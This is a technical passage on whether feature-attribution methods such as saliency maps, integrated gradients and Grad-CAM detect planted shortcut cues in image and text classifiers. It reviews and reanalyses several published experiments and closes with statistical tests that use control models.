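The simplest score is the percentage of images on which the brightest pixel of the map lies inside the mark. Zhou and colleagues instead measure how much of the whole map lies there. If $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, their score is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{mark}} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}.$$

For a model that uses nothing but the mark, a faithful map should have a share close to 100%.

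Another test keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring pixels and measures how much they overlap with the mark. Precision is the fraction of the kept pixels that lie in the mark, and recall is the fraction of the mark that they cover. Zhou and colleagues use both, because keeping every pixel would give perfect recall. Intersection over union combines the two by dividing the number of pixels in both the kept set and the mark by the number in at least one of them.

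These scores can differ widely for the same map. For example, a picture of 32 × 32 pixels might have a 5 × 5 mark in one corner, and its map might give each of the 25 mark pixels a value of 4, one pixel in an animal's eye a value of 5, and each of the other 998 pixels a value of 0.1. A person looking at the heatmap would see a bright corner, but the peak is in the eye, so the map is a miss on the peak score. The mark's share of the map's total value is 100/204.8, or 49%. The 25 highest pixels are the eye pixel and 24 of the mark pixels, so precision and recall are both 96% and the intersection over union is 24/26, or 92%.

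The scores also depend on the size of the mark. In this picture the mark covers 2.4% of the pixels, so a map of random noise would have about 2.4% of its peaks and attribution there. A share of 49% is therefore about 20 times chance, but it would be no better than chance if the mark covered half the picture.

### A white square in the corner of every car

For *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Stan Birchfield trained a small network to tell cats from cars in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, using 300 training images per class. He trained a second network on the same images after adding a white 5 × 5 square to the top left corner of every car. The first network scored 86.5% on unmarked test images and 83.5% on marked ones, so the square had little effect on it.

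The second network's accuracy is 63% without the square and 98% with it, which is enough to estimate how strongly it relies on the square. The marked test set must have the square only on cars, because a network that relied on the square would classify marked cats as cars and couldn't reach 98%. The cats are therefore the same in both test sets. If the classes are equally large, the network correctly classifies at least 96% of cats but only 26–30% of cars without the square.

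The peaks of the maps fell inside the square at these rates:

| | Saliency map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, marked images | 0% | 0% |
| Shortcut model, marked images | 96% | 100% |
| Shortcut model, unmarked images | 56% | 92% |

Both methods perform nearly as well as possible on marked images. The clean model's zeros matter as much as the high rates below them, because sharp edges alone can attract a map. Saliency can reach 96% even if the model's score has levelled off and the gradient vanishes at a fully bright mark, because the peak score ignores the overall strength of a map. A very weak gradient at the square still counts as a hit if the gradients elsewhere are weaker.

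On unmarked images, Grad-CAM's peak lands in the corner 92% of the time, although nothing is there. In the previous section's idealised example, by contrast, the mark's feature map was zero on such images, so Grad-CAM could show nothing. Birchfield attributes the result to Grad-CAM averaging the gradients over a whole feature map, which smooths out pixel noise. This doesn't seem sufficient, because the averaging produces only one weight per feature map. The location of the peak comes from the activations, so some feature map must have been active in the empty corner.

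The experiment is a teaching example with rough numbers. The chapter doesn't state how many test images the peak rates are based on, but all the rates are multiples of four percentage points, which would fit a sample of 25. If so, 96% and 100% differ by one image, while 56% and 92% are 14 and 23 images, a difference that probably isn't due to chance. The experiment used one network of each kind and one mark in one position. The table omits the clean model's results on unmarked images, so it doesn't show whether only the shortcut model peaks in an empty corner. Birchfield didn't test integrated gradients or SmoothGrad. He credits an AI model with writing most of the book.

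### A red patch on the sheep

An experiment with a similar design gave the opposite result for Grad-CAM. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 network, pretrained on ImageNet, to distinguish sheep from cows. Every training image with a sheep had a red square in the bottom right corner, and the test images had none. The network then often classified sheep as cows. For one such sheep, the Grad-CAM map mainly highlights the animal and doesn't reveal that the missing square caused the mistake. Bacha and George consider this unsurprising, since the square isn't in the image.

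They found the patch by searching the training data instead. Let $\theta$ be the network's weights and $\mathcal L(z)$ its loss on a labelled image $z$, a measure of how badly the prediction fits the label. Their influence score for a training image and a test image is the cosine of the angle between two gradients,

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal L(z_{\text{train}}),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal L(z_{\text{test}})\big).$$

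If $S$ is high, a small change to the weights that improves the prediction for the training image also improves it for the test image. If $S$ is negative, training on one image makes the prediction for the other worse. For the misclassified sheep, training images of sheep with the patch had the highest scores. Bacha and George then differentiated $S$ with respect to the pixels of one such training image to map which parts of the *training* image matter for the *test* image. The red patch dominated this map.

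Nobody has to know about the patch to run this procedure, so it is relevant to discovering a shortcut as well as confirming one. But it requires the training images and a mistake that someone has noticed, and an engineer who receives a finished network from elsewhere may have neither. The evidence for the comparison with Grad-CAM is also thin, because it comes from one image of a sheep, with no rate for the other misclassified images.

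Grad-CAM pointed at the empty corner in one experiment but not in the other. The experiments differ in so many respects that any explanation is conjecture.

A fixed corner may be an unusually easy location for a network to learn. Convolutional networks commonly pad the edge of an image with zeros, so a corner produces distinctive activations even when it is empty. A small network trained from scratch on a white corner square might rely partly on those activations to detect the square, and its detector would then stay somewhat active on unmarked images. The red patch was also in a fixed corner, but the pretrained ResNet-18 already had many feature maps that responded strongly to animals, and these responses could easily exceed a weak one in the corner.

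Another possibility is that the maps reflect different kinds of evidence. As with the untagged wrist X-ray, the missing square is evidence for the other class, here "cat". Birchfield's network has a single output for both classes, so a feature map that responds to an unmarked corner could contribute directly to it. The sheep network may have learned only to detect the patch and to output "cow" when there was too little evidence for "sheep". Grad-CAM would then have nothing to highlight in the corner.

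Alternatively, the results may not conflict much. Even at a rate of 92%, Grad-CAM would miss the corner on about one unmarked image in 12, and the sheep could be one of them. Computing the peak score for all the misclassified sheep would settle this. Repeating the cat-and-car experiment with the square at random positions would test the first conjecture.

### All four methods on one X-ray

*When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial for students of medical imaging, applies all four methods to the same shortcut model. The task is to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays of 64 × 64 pixels. Training images with pneumonia have a bright 8 × 8 square in the top left corner, and normal ones have it in the bottom right. The network scores 100% on marked test images and 67.1% on unmarked ones. The clean model's published error rates imply that about 63% of the test images show pneumonia, so without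 the squares the network does little better than always answering "pneumonia".

For one marked pneumonia image, the tutorial reports the share of attribution inside the square and a deletion score. To calculate the deletion score, one erases pixels from highest to lowest attribution and records the class probability along the way. The score is the area under this probability curve, so a lower score means the probability fell sooner.

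| Method | Share inside the square | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 26% | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 27% | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 57% | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM | 2% | 0.78 |

The square covers 1.6% of the image. Integrated gradients gives it about 36 times its proportional share, and the gradient and SmoothGrad give it about 17 times. Grad-CAM gives it 2%, hardly more than a uniform map would. Yet erasing the squares from this image lowered the predicted probability of pneumonia from practically 100% to 40%, so the network used them.

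Grad-CAM ranks last by share and first by pixel erasure. The tutorial attributes the low share to Grad-CAM's coarse grid, but doesn't explain why erasing pixels in Grad-CAM's order was the most effective. With only one image, this result may be due to chance, but the ranking of methods evidently depends partly on which score is used.

The share in this test also counts only the square in the top left, so a map that correctly highlighted the place in the bottom right where a square is missing would score lower. Zhou and colleagues' rule, which counts every place where a mark could appear, would avoid this problem.

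The tutorial includes a fifth method, occlusion, which covers one block of the image at a time and measures the drop in the predicted probability. Nearly 100% of its attribution fell inside the square. The test favoured occlusion because the covering block was the same size as the mark, but the result fits the general advice to change the suspected region and watch the output.

### Bird photographs with five kinds of artefact

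Zhou and colleagues' experiment is larger and gives a stronger guarantee that the networks used the planted cue. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species, 1,200 per species, and trained 100 ResNet-34 networks. For each network, they chose a pair of similar species and one of five alterations at random: blurring, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. These range from a mark anyone would notice to changes a viewer might take for a property of the photograph. Each alteration affects only part of the picture, so there is a correct region for the map to highlight.

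Zhou and colleagues assigned the labels by coin toss and then altered the images of one class. With 200 test images, the probability that a network exceeds 95% accuracy without using the alteration is on the order of $10^{-44}$. Seventy of the 100 networks exceeded 95%, and they graded the maps of those networks.

No method consistently gave the altered region close to 100% of the attribution. SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution using a method from game theory, did best of the five. Its average share was 69% when the altered region covered 40% of the image, so the average altered pixel received a little over three times the attribution of an unaltered one. This is clearly better than chance, but almost a third of the attribution went to pixels that should not have mattered to these networks. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM did worse on average, and integrated gradients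 wasn't included. The methods also differed in which alterations they detected well, so even within this experiment no single ranking covers every kind of shortcut.

These lower scores aren't directly comparable with the 96% and 100% for the white square, because they measure different things. A map with a share of 49% could easily have its peak inside the mark on every image. The small, bright square is also about the easiest target one could design, while a blurred or slightly recoloured region has no sharp edge for a map to concentrate on.

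### Planted words

Text classifiers provide a useful comparison because a planted word has an exact position, so researchers can check whether a method ranks it near the top. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) describes experiments the two carried out with Jasmijn Bastings and others. They invented two words, "zeroa" and "onea", and inserted them into some of the film reviews used to train BERT, a language model, to recognise positive and negative opinions. When a review contained both words, their order determined its label. Some other reviews contained only one of the words and kept their original label, so neither word was informative alone.

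The trained model classified 100% of the altered test reviews correctly, while a model trained on the original reviews did no better than chance. The researchers then measured what proportion of the two planted words each method ranked at the top.

| Method | Precision |
|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 |

The model represents each word as a vector, so the gradient for a word is also a vector, and its length is the nearest equivalent of a saliency map's absolute value. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on altered copies of the text. The plain gradient ranked above integrated gradients here, whereas on the pneumonia X-ray integrated gradients had twice the gradient's share.

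One possible reason is that the shortcut here combines two cues. Integrated gradients can give all the credit to one member of a pair, as it does for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and a precision of 0.71 means that it found 1.4 of the two words on average. Filippova and Ebert report that the task was easy for the methods they tested when there was only one planted word. The ranking also changed with the length of the texts and between BERT and an older type of network. Small technical choices also affected the results, such as how a word's list of gradients is reduced to one number, or which placeholder LIME uses to hide a word. Filippova and Ebert recommend the gradient's length for BERT classifiers and advise repeating the whole test for other kinds of shortcut. There is even less reason to assume that the ranking holds for images.

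### Shortcuts of varying strength

In most of these experiments, the mark appears on every training image of one class. Real shortcuts are usually less reliable, and a network may rely on them only partly. A more informative experiment would train a series of networks with increasingly strong associations between the mark and the class, then check whether the maps highlight the mark more as the association strengthens. The network trained with no association gives the false alarm rate, and the series shows how strong a shortcut must be before a method detects it.

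In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) added a coloured block, with one colour per class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images in steps of 10%, and trained a separate network at each of the 11 levels. They measured reliance as a network's accuracy on images without blocks minus its accuracy on images with blocks at the level it was trained on. This difference starts near zero and becomes more negative as the network comes to depend on the block.

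The experiment tested none of the four methods. It compares methods that score named concepts, such as "smiling" or "blond hair", and it doesn't measure attribution to the block. Tokas and colleagues reasoned that a network that relies more on the block must rely less on real concepts, so they averaged the scores of 26 concepts for faces and 103 for everyday scenes and correlated the average with the accuracy difference. A good method should have a strong positive correlation. Their own method, which hides a concept and measures the change in the output, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on the two datasets. TCAV, an older method based on the network's internal activations, had correlations of 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant. A strong correlation here is closer to flagging a compromised model than to finding the mark, and the test requires a series of networks to compare.

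Bacha and George ran a similar series on photographs of dogs, ships and cars, adding a patch to between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs and then to test images of ships. As the proportion rose, the networks soon began to classify patched ships as dogs, but they still recognised most dogs without a patch until almost every dog in training had one. A growing share of the brightest pixels in the maps of influential training images also fell inside the patch. These maps use gradients and SmoothGrad's averaging, but they are computed on training images and for the influence score $S$, so the series does not show how the ordinary forms of the four methods respond to a weak shortcut.

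Experimenters can also control the mark's strength with coin-toss labels. If they keep each label with probability 0.8 and flip it otherwise, a network that ignores the mark can expect at most 80% accuracy. A network that scores 90% must be using the mark, though it may be using the birds as well. This kind of strength is separate from how conspicuous the mark is. Birchfield suggests that readers shrink the square to 2 × 2 pixels or dim it to grey and compute the maps again, but he doesn't report any results.

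### What follows from a hit or a miss

A hit is stronger evidence of a shortcut when a clean model's map rarely hits the same place. In Birchfield's experiment, the clean model's map never hit the mark on marked images. If the sample was 25 images, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 11%, and a hit by the saliency map would then be at least eight or nine times as likely from the shortcut model as from the clean one. This is good evidence that training on the mark changed how the network treats the corner. An auditor without a clean model for comparison doesn't know the false alarm rate and can't assume that it is low.

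Even a map that reliably highlights the mark doesn't show what the network does with that region. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies that a positive attribution by integrated gradients may not mean that increasing the feature would increase the output. In the planted experiments, the accuracy figures had already established that the networks relied on the mark, so the hits were evidence about the maps. In an audit, the network's reliance on the cue is unknown and the map is used as evidence of it, so the auditor should follow a hit with a test that adds or removes the suspected cue.

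A miss is harder to use, because how much it lowers the probability of a shortcut depends on how often the method misses real ones. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is as likely to rely on a tag as not, and clean models never produce a hit. If the saliency map misses 4% of real shortcuts, as on Birchfield's marked images, a miss lowers the probability of a shortcut from 50% to about 4%. At the 44% miss rate of his unmarked images, it lowers the probability only to 31%. If the method nearly always misses, as Grad-CAM might with small marks like the one on the X-ray, the probability stays close to 50%.

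The auditor seldom knows which of these cases applies, and the experiments don't give a miss rate that applies to other networks and marks. If the training data are available, the auditor can plant a similar tag in a copy of them, train a network that demonstrably relies on it, and count how often the chosen method misses the tag. This isn't possible for a shortcut that nobody suspects, because the auditor wouldn't know what to plant.

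## Measuring the distance between the maps of clean and shortcut models

An experimenter can also compute two networks' maps for the same image and measure the distance between the whole maps, which doesn't require knowing where the mark is. The experimenter would flag a network as compromised if its maps were much further from a clean model's than two clean models' maps are from each other.

Müller and colleagues made this comparison for all four methods on the same networks.

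### Four shortcuts and one control model

They based their planted shortcuts on mistakes that people make when collecting photographs:

- **Dust:** specks cover a few pixels, as if the lens had been dirty whenever someone photographed a particular class.
- **Hue:** the colours of the whole image shift slightly, as they might if one class was photographed in the morning and another in the evening.
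- **Lens:** the border of the image changes, as it might with a different zoom or exposure setting.
- **Sensor:** a faint colour pattern covers the image, like one that a faulty camera sensor might leave.

Müller and colleagues used a DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network, pretrained on other images. They fine-tuned it for up to 40 passes through each of four datasets: ImageNette, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and COVID-QU-Ex, a collection of chest X-rays in three classes. They added the cue before randomly flipping and shifting the training images, so the position of a speck of dust varied, unlike that of the corner squares in the previous section's experiments.

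Let $M_\theta(x_i)$ be the attribution map of image $x_i$ for a clean model with weights $\theta$, and $M_\gamma(x_i)$ the map of the same image for another network. The distance over $N$ images is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert M_\theta(x_i) - M_\gamma(x_i)\big\rVert^2},$$

where the double bars stand for the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared pixel values. The second network is either a control model or one of the shortcut models. The table gives the published distances, with the accuracy on the COVID data in the first row.

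| | No shortcut | Dust | Hue | Lens | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.7 ± 0.6 | 35.8 ± 2.7 | 34.1 ± 1.3 | 35.0 ± 0.0 | 33.7 ± 1.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.5 ± 2.3 | 9.1 ± 2.4 | 8.4 ± 2.4 | 8.1 ± 2.3 | 15.9 ± 1.9 |
| Saliency map | 9.7 ± 2.5 | 11.7 ± 2.7 | 10.8 ± 2.7 | 10.5 ± 2.6 | 11.2 ± 2.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.8 ± 7.8 | 24.4 ± 7.8 | 24.9 ± 7.8 | 25.0 ± 7.7 | 40.2 ± 9.7 |
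| Grad-CAM | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 1.5 ± 0.5 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 2.6 ± 0.3 |

Random guessing among three classes gives 33% accuracy, so all four shortcuts left the networks almost unable to recognise the disease. Müller and colleagues don't report accuracy on marked test images, which would have confirmed that the networks relied on the cues. But some other training failure probably doesn't explain the result, because the same procedure reached 93.7% accuracy on the unaltered X-rays.

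### Distances relative to the control

Müller and colleagues observe that the shortcut models lie even further from the clean model than the control model does. This holds in 15 of the 16 cases (the exception is integrated gradients with dust), but many of the increases are tiny. To see which ones stand out, one can subtract the control distance and divide by the control's spread. For SmoothGrad and the sensor pattern, this gives (15.9 − 7.5)/2.3, or about 3.7. The paper doesn't include this calculation, whose full results are:

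| | Dust | Hue | Lens | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Saliency map | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

The sensor pattern stands out for three methods and dust for one. All the other values are below 1, meaning the increase is smaller than the control's spread. The hue and lens shortcuts damaged the networks as badly as the sensor pattern did, yet they barely changed the maps of any method. So the distance is a poor guide to how much harm a shortcut does.

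Whether a cue is localised or diffuse doesn't explain the pattern either, because the hue shift and the sensor pattern both cover the whole image. Their results may differ because a network can detect the sensor pattern only by treating neighbouring pixels differently, which would give its gradients a texture that a clean model's gradients lack. A network can detect a uniform colour shift without such a texture. Dust may stand out only in Grad-CAM maps because their coarse grid enlarges each speck.

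These ratios are rough. The Grad-CAM distances are given to one decimal place, so with rounding alone, the ratio of 4.8 could be from about 4.0 to 5.7. More seriously, the paper doesn't state what the ± values were calculated over. The formula gives one number for each pair of networks, so the spread must come from repeating the calculation over training runs, datasets or batches of images.

For integrated gradients, the spreads of the control, dust, hue and lens distances are 7.8, 7.8, 7.8 and 7.7. Such close agreement would be very surprising if each spread came from three independent training runs, as the accuracies do, because a standard deviation estimated from three values is typically off by about half. The spread therefore probably comes mostly from something all the columns share, such as the test images. In that case, a small increase in distance could still be consistent across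 images, and the ratios would understate it. But we can't learn from a spread over images how far a second control model would have been from the first.

The text and the caption also differ on whether the distances combine all models and datasets, as the text says, or are for the COVID data, as the caption says. The main conclusion holds either way. Averaged over the four datasets, accuracy falls from 84.8% to 41.2% with the hue shift and to 40.9% with the sensor pattern, so these two are again about equally harmful. Dust is the mildest on average, at 64.2%, but changes the Grad-CAM maps more than hue or lens does.

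Müller and colleagues also describe their findings inconsistently. In the abstract, they call even simple shortcuts difficult to detect with these methods, but in the results section they say that the shortcuts mostly change the maps dramatically, which should allow identification. Their example of a dramatic change is SmoothGrad with the sensor pattern, one of the two clearest cases in the table. The abstract's description fits the hue and lens shortcuts, while the one in the results section fits the sensor pattern.

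The disagreement matters for their proposal to add shortcuts to online pictures so that companies that copy them can't train useful networks. They recommend the sensor pattern because it is harmful, hard to remove and nearly invisible, but it is also the cue that changes the maps most. However, a company with only the altered pictures couldn't measure this change, because it would have no clean images to train a comparison model on.

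### What the formula measures

The factor $1/N$ is outside the square root, so the distance shrinks as the number of images grows. If the two maps of every image are 50 apart, the sum under the root is $2500N$ and the distance is $50/\sqrt{N}$. The same two networks would get a distance of 5 on 100 images and 0.5 on 10,000. Distances from test sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable. Distances within a row of the table can still be compared if all the columns use the same images, because the factor cancels in their ratio.

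Distances for different methods aren't comparable either, because the methods produce numbers on different scales. The control distance is 24.8 for integrated gradients and 0.7 for Grad-CAM, but this doesn't mean that Grad-CAM maps are 35 times as stable. Adebayo and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests with randomised weights by scaling all maps to between −1 and 1 before comparing them.

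Two maps that highlight the same places can still have a large L2 distance between them if one network's gradients are twice as large everywhere. This can happen because one network is wrong. Müller and colleagues describe the saliency map as the gradient of the loss, which in a two-class network is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct class. This factor is 0.01 when $p = 0.99$ and 0.90 when $p = 0.10$. On an image without the cue, a confidently wrong shortcut model could thus have a far stronger map than a clean one, whichever places the map highlights. The saliency distances in the table exceed the control by only 8–21%, so this effect was probably small here, perhaps because the images carried the cue. The paper doesn't specify whether they did.

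Subtracting two distances can also make a real shift look too small. Suppose retraining adds independent noise to each map, with an expected squared size of $\sigma^2$, and the shortcut shifts the map by $\Delta$. The squared distances are then, on average,

$$D_{\text{control}}^2 \propto 2\sigma^2, \qquad D_{\text{shortcut}}^2 \propto 2\sigma^2 + \lVert\Delta\rVert^2.$$

For the saliency map and dust, the distance rises by 2.0, from 9.7 to 11.7, but the estimated shift is $\sqrt{11.7^2 - 9.7^2}$, or about 6.5. This suggests that the maps contain more information about the dust than the rise in distance indicates. The shortcut model is still no easier to flag, because an auditor sees only the total distance of 11.7, which is within one spread of the control.

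The distance also leaves out where the maps differ. In Müller and colleagues' example pictures, the SmoothGrad maps of the lens model concentrate on the outer part of the image, and those of the dust model on small scattered spots. Someone looking at these pictures could form a good idea of the cue, yet the lens model's SmoothGrad distance is only 0.3 spreads above the control. The pictures are a few selected cases, so they don't establish how often a person would notice the cue.

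### Watermarked X-rays and cosine similarity

Cosine similarity removes the effect of overall strength. For two maps $a$ and $b$, treated as lists of pixel values, it is

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two maps equals 1 when one map is a positive multiple of the other, 0 when they have no overlap, and −1 when one is a negative multiple of the other.

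Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, used it to compare networks trained on chest X-rays with and without watermarks. They invented a symbol for each of five diagnoses, such as an enlarged heart. In the shortcut data, 81% of the images carried the symbols for the correct diagnoses, 9% carried the symbols for the incorrect ones, and 10% carried none. This association is weaker than in most planted-shortcut experiments.

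They trained two kinds of network. One was an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) that learned from the labels. The other used CLIP, a method that trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its description, here an X-ray and the radiologist's report, get similar internal representations. To make a diagnosis, the CLIP model compares the X-ray's representation with the average representation of 50 reports that mention only that diagnosis.

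The test set was 234 X-rays from CheXpert, another hospital collection. Palepu and Beam measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. One version of the test set has the symbol on every positive image, and another has it on every negative image.

| | No symbols | Symbols on positive images | Symbols on negative images |
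|---|---|---|---|
| Clean CNN | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Shortcut CNN | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Clean CLIP model | 0.749 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| Shortcut CLIP model | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |

The shortcut CNN performs as well as the clean one on images without symbols, so no test on unmarked images could have exposed the shortcut. When the symbols are on the wrong images, it is almost always wrong. It had learned to recognize both the disease and the symbols, and it followed the symbols when the two conflicted.

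Palepu and Beam then computed integrated gradients with SmoothGrad's averaging for every test image. The CNN's maps changed a lot with the training data, and the shortcut CNN's maps also changed when the symbols were added to an image. The CLIP models' maps stayed highly similar in both comparisons. Palepu and Beam see this as further evidence that CLIP is relatively robust to shortcuts.

The maps come from the networks in the table, whose AUCs make this hard to accept. The shortcut CLIP model's AUC drops from 0.946 to 0.165 when the watermarks move from positive to negative images, so in about 83% of pairs it scores a marked patient without the condition above an unmarked patient with it. The model relies heavily on the watermark, though less than the CNN does, and the difference grew after both were briefly retrained on unmarked X-rays (AUC 0.648 for CLIP against 0.012 for the CNN). An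 auditor who trusted the similarity of the maps would have passed the CLIP model.

The CNN result has the opposite weakness. Palepu and Beam trained one network of each kind and no control model. Two clean CNNs might also have had quite different maps, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between the clean and shortcut CNNs is due to the watermark. The comparison of marked and unmarked images avoids this problem because both maps come from the same network. However, the auditor has to know the cue to make this comparison, so it can only confirm a suspected shortcut.

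### What L2, cosine and rank correlation ignore

Rank correlation is a third common choice. It ranks the pixels in each map from weakest to strongest and measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

An example shows how the three measures differ. Suppose every value in a map of 224 × 224 pixels is close to 1, and we either double all the values or raise the 100 pixels of a small mark to 50.

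| Change to the map | L2 distance | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values double | 224 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| The mark rises to 50 | 490 | 0.45 | 0.996 |

The doubling changes the L2 distance, even though the map still highlights the same pixels. Cosine similarity is unaffected by the doubling but changes a lot with the mark. Rank correlation barely changes with the mark, because only 100 of about 50,000 pixels have moved far in the ranking. It would therefore be a bad choice for flagging a small tag, however bright the tag is in the map. It is more useful when a few extreme values would otherwise dominate the comparison.

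All three measures compare pixels at the same position and don't account for how far apart different positions are. Moving the bright mark 10 pixels to the side gives the same L2 distance (693) and cosine similarity (0.20) between the old and new maps as moving it to the opposite corner. An auditor would probably consider a highlight that shifted by 10 pixels to be the same highlight.

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, tested six measures of the distance between maps. They moved a highlighted region across a small image in 100 steps, and in a second test they added increasing noise. All six distances grew as they should. The L2 distance and SSIM varied more than the others in the noise test, and the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap, was unstable for small regions. The Wasserstein distance measures how far attribution has to move to turn one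 map into the other, so it takes position into account, but it required a lot of computation. Fel and colleagues chose one minus the absolute value of the rank correlation, which counts a map with exactly the reverse ranking as identical to the original.

Cosine similarity also depends on how signs are treated. If two maps consist of independent, normally distributed noise, their expected cosine similarity is 0 when the signs are kept. When both maps contain absolute values, as the usual saliency map does, it is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, because all the values are positive. So a similarity of 0.6 can mean considerable agreement if the signs were kept, or none at all if they were removed. Fel and colleagues point out a related effect in integrated gradients, where multiplying by the pixel values can make the maps of different networks look more alike. This may have contributed to the similarity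 of the CLIP maps, but it can't fully explain it, because the CNN's maps involved the same multiplication.

### How much maps vary between identically trained networks

*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) used retrained networks as a baseline before Müller and colleagues did. It studied text classifiers whose attention weights, which determine how strongly each word contributes to the network's internal summary, are often read as explanations. Other researchers had shown that very different weights could yield the same predictions. The paper trained eight models from different random starting points to measure how much the weights normally vary. On one class of a diabetes dataset, retraining alone changed the weights so much that the earlier results looked less impressive.

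For image networks, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured this variation with 30 networks per condition. They calculated the average map $\mu$ of an image and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each pixel across the networks. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}.$$

An SNR below 1 means that a network's map depends more on random variation in its training than on what all the networks have in common. If the noise is independent across networks, the expected cosine similarity between two networks' maps is roughly $\text{SNR}^2/(1 + \text{SNR}^2)$. The table gives the published ratios for ResNet-18 networks on ImageNette and the similarities calculated from them with this formula.

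| | SNR | Approximate cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with signs | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad on integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 2.36 | 0.85 |

Two clean networks with nearly the same accuracy can thus have integrated gradients maps with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. This is a reason to be cautious about the low similarity between the maps of Palepu and Beam's CNNs. Their networks were pretrained, which probably reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. When Woerl and colleagues gave all networks the same starting weights, the SNR of the gradients rose only from 0.69 to 0.83, since the order of the training images still differed.

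Grad-CAM's maps vary least. This may be why Grad-CAM had the highest values in the reanalysis of Müller and colleagues' distances, since variation can hide only shifts of about its own size or smaller. Fel and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They trained five networks on different parts of CIFAR-10 and measured how well the distance between two networks' maps of an image shows whether both classified it correctly or only one did. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation), Grad-CAM scored 0.64, the saliency map and SmoothGrad each scored 0.15, and integrated gradients scored 0.11. However, a stable map isn't sufficient for detecting shortcuts, as Grad-CAM's distances for the hue and lens shortcuts were still within the control's range.

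More recent work shows that the baseline for this comparison depends on what varies when the networks are retrained. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks, varying only one source of randomness in each pool: the starting weights, the order of the data, or the units that dropout switches off during training. For both saliency maps and integrated gradients, they measured how much the top-ranked features overlapped between networks. On tabular data, different starting weights generally led to the least agreement, while on images the three sources differed less in their effect. The researchers compared two networks' maps only on inputs that both assigned to the same class. This rule would also help in shortcut experiments, because it keeps differences in the predicted class from being counted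 as differences in the features behind a prediction.

The type of network matters more. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used several pretrained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images, and trained ten variants of each. Among the networks that predicted the ratings well and weren't mainly tracking image quality, maps were typically stable across variants of the same type. Maps from different types agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted equally well, so a ResNet can't serve as a control for a DenseNet. The stability within a type is less surprising because the pretrained parts stayed frozen and only a small added part was trained.

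Random pairs of maps provide a reference for a large distance. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) calculated the average similarity of 50 randomly chosen pairs and treated any lower similarity as a sign that a map had lost its connection to the original. Together with the control distance, this average would show whether a shortcut changes a map slightly or makes it as different as another patient's map.

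### A test with several control models

With only one control model, a larger distance for the suspect network is weak evidence of a shortcut. Even if the suspect is clean and was trained in the same way as the other two models, its distance from the first clean model will exceed the control's half the time.

Several control models allow a proper test. An auditor trains $m$ clean models and, for each of the $m + 1$ networks including the suspect, calculates the average distance between its maps and those of all the others. If the suspect is no different from the rest, the probability that it has the largest average is $1/(m+1)$, so 19 controls give a false alarm rate of 5%. The test requires no assumption about the distribution of the distances and doesn't depend on what a published ± value means. Someone who tries all four methods and reports the best result needs more controls, because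 the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 20%. With 79 controls, each method's false alarm rate is 1.25% and the total is at most 5%.

More controls also make the test more sensitive. Woerl and colleagues found that averaging the maps of $n$ networks raises the SNR by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, which is 5.5 for 30 networks. Comparing the suspect with the average map of many clean models therefore removes most of the noise in the reference. Suppose the shortcut shifts a map by as much as retraining typically does, so that $\lVert\Delta\rVert = \sigma$. The shortcut model is then about 1.22 times as far from a single clean model as a control is, and about 1.41 times as far from the average.

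Nobody appears to have repeated Müller and colleagues' four-method comparison with a set of controls like this. The closest recent work, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), applies permutation tests, but to the ranking of image regions over a whole dataset.

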